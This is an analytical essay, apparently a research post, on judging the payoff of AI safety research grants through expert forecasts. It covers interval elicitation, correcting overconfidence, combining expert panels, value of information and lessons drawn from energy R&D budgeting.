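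Another approach is to break the payoff into steps. For GovAI, the organiser tried a 12 percent chance that developers build AGI before 2030, a 30 percent chance that this happens in Britain, a 90 percent chance that the developer is then Google DeepMind, and an increase from 50 to 55 percent in the chance that it goes well. Multiplying these gives a risk reduction of 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.16 percentage points. (The organiser's published figure was half that, which would fit an increase to 52.5 percent.) The steps make the reasoning easier to criticise, and we will eventually learn how the first three turn out. The last step is the payoff itself, and the organiser thought that a better estimate of it could be anywhere from below 0.5 percent to above 5 percent, a tenfold range that no later observation would narrow.

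### Ratings without probabilities

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) avoided these difficulties in a larger survey, *Expert Survey*, by asking an easier question. They asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm ("importance"), and that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress ("tractability"). O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to score each area's promise.

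These ratings measure how strongly people agree, not how much they expect the research to achieve. One expert might strongly agree because they consider a 2 percent reduction in risk significant, while another might require 20 percent. Nobody can later check whether a rating of 4 was right, so the survey can't show whether the experts are well calibrated. The size of the product has no clear meaning either, since an area that scores 20 is not necessarily twice as good an investment as one that scores 10.

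The ranking is also less certain than it looks. The highest-ranked area, predicting which abilities emerge as models grow, scored 21.25 from three ratings for importance and four for tractability. The fifth-ranked area, evaluating models' hacking abilities, scored 19.13 from four ratings of each kind. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7, a score based on four ratings of each kind has a standard error of about 2.2, as large as the gap between first and fifth place. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

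The survey's organizers mainly invited people who had written key papers in each area, and encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well. About one in ten of those invited took part. These people understand the work, but they also believe in it enough to have made it their career. If their enthusiasm is similar across areas, it raises all the scores without changing the ranking.

The survey is best used as a list of areas to look into. The experts rated eight areas, including ways of keeping a model's internal data secure, as important but not tractable with $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. That is plausible, but the experts considered only one budget, so their answers don't show whether $50 million would be enough.

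### Conclusions that depend on an unscored number

The result of a precise calculation may depend on an estimate that nobody can check. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research lowers the hazard, which is the monthly risk of people losing control of AI. The model's central unknown is how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this.

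Gan therefore infers it from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group put the risk of catastrophe at 75 percent if development continues at full speed, and at about 40 percent if outside assessors limit each company's risk. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause during which safety research keeps its usual share of computing power.

A probability P corresponds to a total hazard of −ln(1 − P), so the pause has to reduce the hazard from 1.386 to 0.511. If a month of safety research multiplies all later hazard by e^(−σ), and the small risk during the pause itself is ignored, then

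1.386 × e^(−12σ) = 0.511

This gives σ = 0.083, which means that each month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Including the risk during the pause raises σ to 0.086.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can keep the hazard below about 5 percent a month without delaying any stage of AI development by more than a year. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both limits. At 0.69 times the fitted value, one policy can. It devotes a year entirely to safety research before development resumes, and leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe.

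The starting risk of 75 percent matters much less to these thresholds. Gan repeated the analysis with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the hazard limit in proportion, and the thresholds stayed the same. The estimate of how much research reduces the risk matters a great deal. If another forecaster thought the same pause would lower the risk from 75 percent only to 55 percent, the same method would give a productivity 0.56 times Gan's. The rest of the model would need refitting too, so the promises would not necessarily become impossible. But a disagreement of 15 percentage points about an unobservable payoff can lower productivity by as much as the gap between Gan's fitted value and the point at which the promises become impossible.

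*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, uses the same estimate. In it, moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Gan states clearly that these numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates. Someone who sees "75 to 51 percent" in a funding proposal might not realise this.

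Gan's treatment of uncertainty shows that the part of an expert's forecast that matters here is a low percentile. A regulator that wants a guarantee needs to know the lowest productivity it cannot rule out, which neither the median nor the width of the interval gives. An overprecise and hopeful expert would mislead the regulator most at that low percentile.

### What carries over from energy research

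A survey of AI safety experts might be more informative if it were designed like the energy surveys. In those surveys, each expert forecast the same quantity at several budgets, so the difference between an expert's medians at two budgets was their forecast of what the extra money would achieve. Copying this design for AI safety would run into three problems.

AI safety research has no agreed measure of success that can be used to check forecasts later. Energy experts disagreed about future costs, but they all accepted cents per kilowatt-hour as a measure of success, and anyone can look up the cost later. For the audit programme, the share of planted faults that auditors find could serve as such a measure. However, it would not help the funder compare audits with interpretability research, and auditors might get better at finding planted faults without getting better at finding real ones.

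It is also harder in AI safety than in energy to estimate what would happen without the grant. Nobody observes what an energy technology would have cost under a different budget, but government research budgets are at least a known starting point. In AI safety, companies and other funders may be about to do the same work, sometimes without announcing it. Two experts could agree on how well audits will work in 2029 and still forecast very different payoffs from the grant, because one of them expects an AI company to develop the same technique anyway.

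The third problem is that safety research can do harm. When Nemet and colleagues prepared the energy data, they made sure that a larger budget never went with higher costs. The same rule in an AI safety survey would remove serious opinions. Some safety work also makes AI more capable, and in Gan's second paper this possibility increases a regulator's loss from committing to a fixed plan before it knows how safety research works. A flawed audit could also reassure a company that should be worried. In the valuation of the nine grants, one researcher's interval for GovAI ran from −16 to 54.

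Negative payoffs can also pull an expert's median towards zero, where the relative range is unreliable. In the grant experiment, the organiser's method for averaging the researchers' answers did not work for values below zero.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI safety is that experts give wider ranges in interviews than online. If this happens because interviewers prompt people to consider more possibilities, it should apply to any subject. But the size of the effect could be quite different, and nobody has confirmed the cause even for energy forecasts.

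The finding that larger budgets left relative ranges about as wide as before applies much less readily to AI safety research. It averaged opposite results for solar power and biofuels, and a funder cannot know which of these a given area of safety research resembles. Carbon capture, another young field, may be the closest match, but the surveys contain too few forecasts of it to help. In AI safety, as in energy, forecasts at different budgets would not show how much anyone would learn from the research.

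A funder could still borrow the design for a single programme. It could ask each expert what share of planted faults auditors will find in 2029 if the programme gets nothing, $2 million a year or $10 million a year, and accept answers in which the share falls as the budget rises. The funder will see an outcome only for the budget it chooses. That is enough to check the expert's interval for that budget, but the payoff will still be the difference between the share auditors measure and the share the expert forecast for a different budget.

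## Correcting an interval and using it to allocate funds

A funder should first improve the question it uses to ask an expert for an interval, then widen the interval if the expert's earlier ones missed the outcome too often. A better question makes the expert's intervals miss less often, so a correction based on answers to the old question would be too large. After both steps, the funder should combine the experts' forecasts and decide what to fund.

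### Asking for the interval

People give different intervals when asked for a p10 and a p90 separately than when asked for a single 80 percent range, though the two requests are equivalent. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern describes an experiment in which the single ranges contained the truth 39 percent of the time and the intervals built from separate answers contained it 57 percent of the time. Hu and Simmons (2023) cite a likely reason, which is that answering two questions makes people search their memory twice and find a wider range of evidence. The benefit was slight in the research they describe, and even 57 percent is far below the intended 80.

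Hu and Simmons also cite experiments in which people became less overconfident after considering how they might be wrong. The funder could ask the expert to imagine that the audit programme produced a gain of only 2 points and explain what happened, then to do the same for a gain of 50.

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a format with four steps:

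1. What is the lowest the value could realistically be?
2. What is the highest?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the interval from lowest to highest contains the true value?

The expert chooses the confidence level, and the analyst converts the answer to an 80 percent interval by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80 and dividing by the stated confidence. Suppose an expert gives a low of 10 points, a high of 35 and a best guess of 20, with 60 percent confidence. The distances of 10 and 15 points grow by a third, so the interval becomes about 7 to 40. This linear rule is an approximation. If the expert's belief follows a bell curve, the distances should grow by about half, which gives an interval of about 5 to 43.

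In three studies of epidemiologists and ecologists, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that 80 percent intervals from the four-step question contained 68 percent of outcomes. That is much better than in earlier studies, but those used different questions and people. In a direct comparison with a format that fixes the confidence level in advance, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether asking for the extremes before the best guess makes a difference.

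In another format, the expert assigns a probability to each of several bins that together cover all possible values. In experiments for a dissertation, Haran found that this format produced clearly higher coverage than either 90 percent intervals or separate 5th and 95th percentiles. However, the overconfident American economists also assign probabilities to ranges, so the format doesn't eliminate overprecision. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer tool that infers a range from a person's choices instead of asking for direct estimates. The tool greatly reduced overconfidence in four experiments.

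### Discussing, then revising in private

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) combined the four-step question with a discussion. The 76 participants forecast 14 quantities for the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish at one reef. After answering privately, they were randomly assigned to one of eight groups, saw the other members' anonymous estimates and exchanged comments by email for ten days. They then revised their answers privately and did not have to agree. The researchers averaged each group's answers.

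The median group's 80 percent intervals contained 69 percent of outcomes before the discussion and 77 percent after it. The median width of the intervals did not change, since some people widened theirs and others narrowed them. Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The gain in coverage therefore seems to have come from better-placed intervals, not wider ones. By contrast, interviews with energy experts produced wider ranges, but their effect on coverage is unknown.

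The improvement is small in absolute terms. Only 13 outcomes became known, so a gain of 8 percentage points amounts to one more hit, and all eight groups were forecasting the same 13 outcomes. No comparison group revised its answers without a discussion. Part of the benefit came from clearing up mistakes. Two questions were ambiguous even though the agencies collecting the data had reviewed them, and one participant corrected a best guess of 60 starfish per survey tow to 0.6.

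Hemming and colleagues also looked for ways to pick the best forecasters in advance. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy, and the most accurate and best-calibrated participants had not been nominated by their peers. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people who finished. A funder should therefore focus on assembling a panel of about ten, to allow for dropouts, rather than on finding the best expert.

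### Widening by the record

If an expert's 80 percent intervals have contained fewer than 80 percent of outcomes, the funder can widen the next one. Suppose they have contained only 40 percent, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on the expert's median. An interval that contains 40 percent of outcomes extends 0.524 standard deviations of the error on each side of the median, while one that contains 80 percent extends 1.282. The funder would therefore multiply the width of the next interval by 1.282/0.524, or about 2.4.

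| Past coverage of 80% intervals | Reach on each side, in standard deviations | Multiply the width by |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.52 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.28 | 1.0 |

Multipliers as large as the one in the top row are realistic. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that people's intervals were sometimes only 40 percent as wide as they needed to be, which calls for a multiplier of 2.5. A multiplier of 2.4 widens the forecast of 16 to 24 points for the audit programme to about 10 to 30.

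The record has to come from similar questions, with a similar horizon and the same format. Intervals from the four-step question contained 68 percent of outcomes, so they need a multiplier of only 1.3. If the funder switched to that format but kept the old multiplier of 2.4, the intervals would contain about 98 percent of outcomes and be nearly twice as wide as necessary.

A short record also makes the multiplier very uncertain. If 8 of 20 intervals contained the outcome, the 95 percent confidence interval for the expert's true coverage runs from 19 to 64 percent, so the right multiplier could be anything from 1.4 to 5.3. The funder can make the estimate more stable by using the other experts' records. If their coverage is 60 percent, the funder could add 20 forecasts with 12 hits to the expert's record. The expert's estimated coverage then becomes 20 out of 40, and the multiplier falls to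 1.9. The number of forecasts to add depends on how similar the funder judges the experts to be.

The funder can avoid assuming a bell curve if it recorded the size of each past error. It divides each error by the distance from the median to the end of the interval on the side where the outcome fell. If 16 of the 20 ratios are below 2.1, multiplying both distances by 2.1 would have put 80 percent of the outcomes inside their intervals. Farmer and Lafond also base the width of their intervals for technology costs on past errors.

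When an interval's centre is biased, the right correction is to shift the interval rather than widen it. Suppose an expert correctly states that outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, but always centres the forecast about 15 points too high. The expert's 80 percent intervals will then contain about 40 percent of outcomes. Multiplying their width by 2.4 makes them 63 points wide and raises coverage to about 95 percent, and nearly all the outcomes they still miss fall below the interval. Moving the intervals down by 15 points gives 80 percent coverage at the original width of 26 points. But a bias found in one period, such as the wind experts' pessimism, may not last into the next.

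A single multiplier can also produce impossible values. Stretching the 5-to-45-point forecast by 2.4 on each side of its median of 20 gives −17 to 81, but auditors who already find 40 percent of the faults can gain at most 60 points. The funder could instead stretch the interval on a scale that keeps values within the possible range, such as the logarithm of the odds of finding a fault, which gives −15 to 57. This interval is probably still too wide, because an expert with poor coverage has usually missed more often with narrow intervals than with wide ones. A multiplier averaged over both will stretch the wide ones too far.

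### Combining the panel

Averaging the experts' probabilities and averaging their percentiles give intervals of different widths. For the three experts in the divided audit panel, who expect gains of 10, 20 and 30 points, averaging the probabilities gives an 80 percent interval of 7 to 33, while averaging the p10s and p90s gives 14 to 26. If the three instead expected gains of 0, 20 and 40 points, the first interval would widen to between −3 and 43, while the second would still be 14 to 26.

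Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves that whenever analysts average experts' percentiles, the combined variance does not depend on how far apart the experts are and is never larger than the average of their own variances. Averaging probabilities instead adds the experts' disagreement to that average.

Cooke then compared three ways of combining experts' judgments in 49 panels, using 580 seed questions. For each combination, he tested whether outcomes fell between the stated percentiles as often as they should. His own method sets "performance weights" from the experts' answers to the seed questions.

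| Method | Panels that fail the accuracy test at the 5% level | Average information score (higher is narrower) |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, equal weights | 2 of 49 | 0.49 |
| Average the probabilities, performance weights | 3 of 49 | 1.01 |
| Average the percentiles | 28 of 49 | 1.03 |

Performance weights seem to give intervals about as narrow as those from averaged percentiles, with far fewer failures. But Cooke scored them on the same questions that he had used to set the weights, which favors them in the comparison. Most panels also had fewer than 20 such questions, so passing the test is weak evidence of good calibration. A funder of AI safety research could write its own questions from experiments that other teams have finished but not yet published. Hemming has since described how to add performance weights to the protocol used for the reef forecasts.

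There is also a case for averaging percentiles. In *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?*, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2013) show that averaging percentiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, but always a narrower distribution. Using forecasts of American growth and inflation, they argue that averaging percentiles can also produce better forecasts. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the experts' probabilities instead of the mean, and finds that this improves calibration when experts are independent and individually well calibrated.

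That condition probably explains why the studies disagree. Only 26 percent of the experts in Cooke's panels passed the accuracy test on their own. The extra width that comes from experts' disagreement makes up for some of the uncertainty that overprecise experts leave out, but it makes the combined interval too wide when each expert is calibrated. If the funder has not adjusted the experts' intervals, it should therefore average their probabilities. If it has already widened each interval based on a reliable record, averaging percentiles becomes much more defensible, because averaging probabilities would correct for overprecision twice. In the divided panel, widening by a factor of 2.4 raises each expert's standard deviation from 5 to about 12, and averaging the probabilities afterwards would give a combined standard deviation of nearly 15.

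### When width changes the decision

Suppose the funder cares only about the average gain and has to choose once between the audit programme and a rival that will certainly add 15 points for the same price. If the audit forecast has a mean of 20, the funder should choose audits whether the interval is 16 to 24 or 0 to 40.

Anadón, Baker and Bosetti, in *Integrating uncertainty into public energy research and development decisions*, review when this simple reasoning fails. It can fail when the decision-maker wants to avoid risk, when the benefits jump at some threshold, or when the decision-maker can decide again once results arrive. In some energy studies, using the full range of outcomes led to much the same decision as using a best guess, and in others it did not. They add that it is hard to know beforehand which will happen.

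The chance to revise the decision makes the largest difference here. Suppose the funder could learn, before choosing, how much the audit programme would achieve. It would switch to the rival if the result would be below 15 points. The value of learning first is the average gain from being able to switch. If the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 20, this gain can be calculated from the standard deviation.

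| 80% interval for the audit programme | Standard deviation | Value of learning the gain first |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 3.1 | 0.07 points |
| 10 to 30 (the same forecast, widened by 2.4) | 7.6 | 1.2 points |
| 0 to 40 | 15.6 | 4.0 points |

An interval five times as wide makes the information more than fifty times as valuable. With the narrow forecast, the funder would almost never change its mind, so a pilot would waste money. But if that forecast is overprecise, a funder that took 16 to 24 at face value would skip a pilot that might be well worth paying for, as the middle row shows.

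No pilot reveals the exact gain, so these figures are upper limits. A pilot that reduced the standard deviation of the widest forecast from 15.6 to 10 would be worth about 2.7 points. The funder should compare that with the pilot's cost and with the loss from waiting, which may be large if the models that need auditing arrive soon.

### How widening inflates a skewed payoff

The forecasts in the table are symmetric, so widening them leaves the mean at 20. Many research payoffs are lopsided, because a programme can achieve only a little less than expected but a great deal more. Analysts often describe such a payoff with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve. Its mean is

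median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Because σ is squared, the mean climbs steeply as the interval widens.

| 90% interval | Median | σ | Mean | Share of the mean from the best 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 17% |
| 0.1 to 100 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 29 | 68% |

The second interval is three times as wide as the first on a logarithmic scale. That is the right correction for an expert whose 90 percent intervals have contained about 42 percent of outcomes, which is fairly common. The funder has learned only that the expert is less reliable than it thought, yet the project now looks seven times as good.

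About two-thirds of the new mean comes from payoffs above 100, which lie outside the interval the expert gave. The expert never said how large those payoffs could be. If payoffs can't exceed 100, and any higher result counts as 100, the mean falls from 29 to 14.

In the valuation of nine AI safety grants, for example, one researcher's 90 percent interval for the grant to GovAI ran from 0.1 to 1,000, on a scale where all nine grants together were worth about 100. A lognormal distribution with that interval has a mean of about 500, which would make this one grant worth about five times as much as all nine together.

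One reply is to widen the interval while keeping the mean fixed instead of the median. For the first interval in the table, this keeps the mean at 4 and gives a range of 0.014 to 14, with a median of 0.45. The funder then concludes that the project will probably achieve less than the expert said, but has a small chance of achieving much more. Either choice could be right, and the funder could find out which with enough past forecasts. If about half of the outcomes fell below the expert's medians, the funder has good reason to keep the medians fixed.

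### Marking down the most attractive estimate

A better reply is to ask what the expert's errors imply about the centre of the forecast. If past errors were large enough to justify a wider interval, they also justify relying less on the expert's central estimate and more on what similar programmes have achieved. Statisticians call the second kind of information a prior, and call the adjustment shrinkage. When both the prior and the errors follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

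prior mean + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (estimate − prior mean)

Here τ is the standard deviation of true payoffs across similar programmes and s is the standard deviation of the expert's errors. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the prior mean.

For a lognormal payoff, the funder can apply the formula to logarithms. Suppose comparable programmes had a median payoff of 1 and a mean of 1.6, and nine in ten achieved between about 0.2 and 5. After shrinkage, the forecast of 1 to 10 has a mean of 2.6, and the forecast of 0.1 to 100 has a mean of 1.9. The wide forecast looked seven times as good as the narrow one before shrinkage, but now looks slightly worse, and only a little better than a typical programme.

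Shrinkage also counters the selection effect that probably made ChatGPT overrate the mathematical problems it chose. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. It arises even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten programmes have true payoffs that average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 5, and the errors in the estimates have the same standard deviation. The highest estimate will average about 21, but that programme's true payoff will average about 15. If the errors have a standard deviation of 15, the highest estimate will average about 34 and the true payoff about 12. Shrinking every estimate by the formula removes the expected overestimate. It can also change which programme ranks first if some estimates are less reliable than others.

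So width can matter even for a one-off choice, if it shows how unreliable the estimate is. But it is safer to estimate s from the expert's past errors than from the stated width. Economists' stated uncertainty about growth more than a year ahead barely predicted their errors, and if the same is true of AI safety experts, shrinking by stated width would mostly penalise those who are candid about their uncertainty. If an expert has already taken the results of similar programmes into account, the forecast is already partly shrunk, and repeating that adjustment would make it too pessimistic.

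In AI safety, the prior is the weakest part of the correction, because nobody has a list of past safety programmes with their measured reductions in risk. For ordinary machine-learning experiments, researchers can measure how much to adjust a forecast. In one case, results averaged 0.8 units for each unit that Claude Opus 5.5 had predicted. A funder that believes most of the good comes from a few extraordinary successes will choose a prior with a long upper tail, which shrinks high estimates less. That belief may be correct, but the funder should state it because it can determine the result.

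### Elicited ranges in an energy budget

Chan and Anadon, in *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy*, show how a government could use experts' ranges to divide a research budget. They started with forecasts by about 100 American experts of how technologies would improve at different levels of research spending. They drew possible futures at random from these forecasts, letting related technologies improve together because a breakthrough in one often helps another. They then used an economic model of the energy system to estimate the benefits of each future, because technologies compete and two research successes may be worth less than the sum of their separate values. Finally, they searched for the division of the budget with the highest net benefit.

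Chan and Anadon found that returns were highest for energy storage and solar power, and that the benefits could justify ten times the 2012 budget for the six areas they studied. Uncertainty about the benefits grew with spending, which is compatible with the flat relative ranges in the cost surveys. They call the results indicative. The forecasts date from 2009 to 2011, and experts from those years proved too pessimistic about solar costs, so the exact budgets are less reliable than the method.

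Chan and Anadon's budget uses one set of experts. In *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff asked which budgets remain good choices when experts and models disagree. They considered low, medium and high spending on each of five technologies, which makes 3⁵ = 243 portfolios. They estimated each portfolio's expected total cost under nine sets of beliefs, pairing each of the surveys by Harvard, the University of Massachusetts and FEEM with each of three models of climate damage. They then discarded every portfolio that some other portfolio beat under all nine.

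Sixteen portfolios survived with a carbon tax of $125 a tonne. All of them funded solar power and electricity from biomass at the high level, so a government could fund those two without settling who was right. The survivors differed on nuclear power, biofuels and carbon capture, and their total budgets ran from $81 million to $511 million a year. The beliefs conflicted more under weaker climate policy, and 37 portfolios survived with a tax of $50 and 56 with no tax.

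The method also shows which disagreement is worth resolving. For nuclear power, the best level of spending depended mainly on the climate model. High spending was best under one model for almost any mix of the three surveys, and medium spending was best under the other two. More interviews with nuclear engineers would therefore do little to settle the nuclear budget, whereas better research on climate damage might. For biofuels and carbon capture, the disagreement came mostly from the surveys.

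Kanyako and colleagues rank portfolios by average cost within each set of beliefs, so the width of each expert's interval matters little in this analysis. The result is robust to disagreement among the three surveys, but not to a mistake they all share.

A funder can do a small version of this by hand. In the divided audit panel, the three experts expect the programme to add 10, 20 and 30 points respectively, and all expect the rival to add 15. If half the money buys half the gain, splitting the budget adds 12.5, 17.5 or 22.5 points. No option beats another under every expert's forecast, so the funder keeps all three. The funder would rule out a further programme that all three experts expect to add 12 points, because they all expect the rival to add more.

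The forecast of 10 points is the only reason to prefer the rival, so the funder should check that expert's record before letting the forecast rule out the audit programme. If the record is sound, the funder could pay for the programme's first year and hold back the rest of the money until it sees whether the gains seem closer to 10 points or 30.
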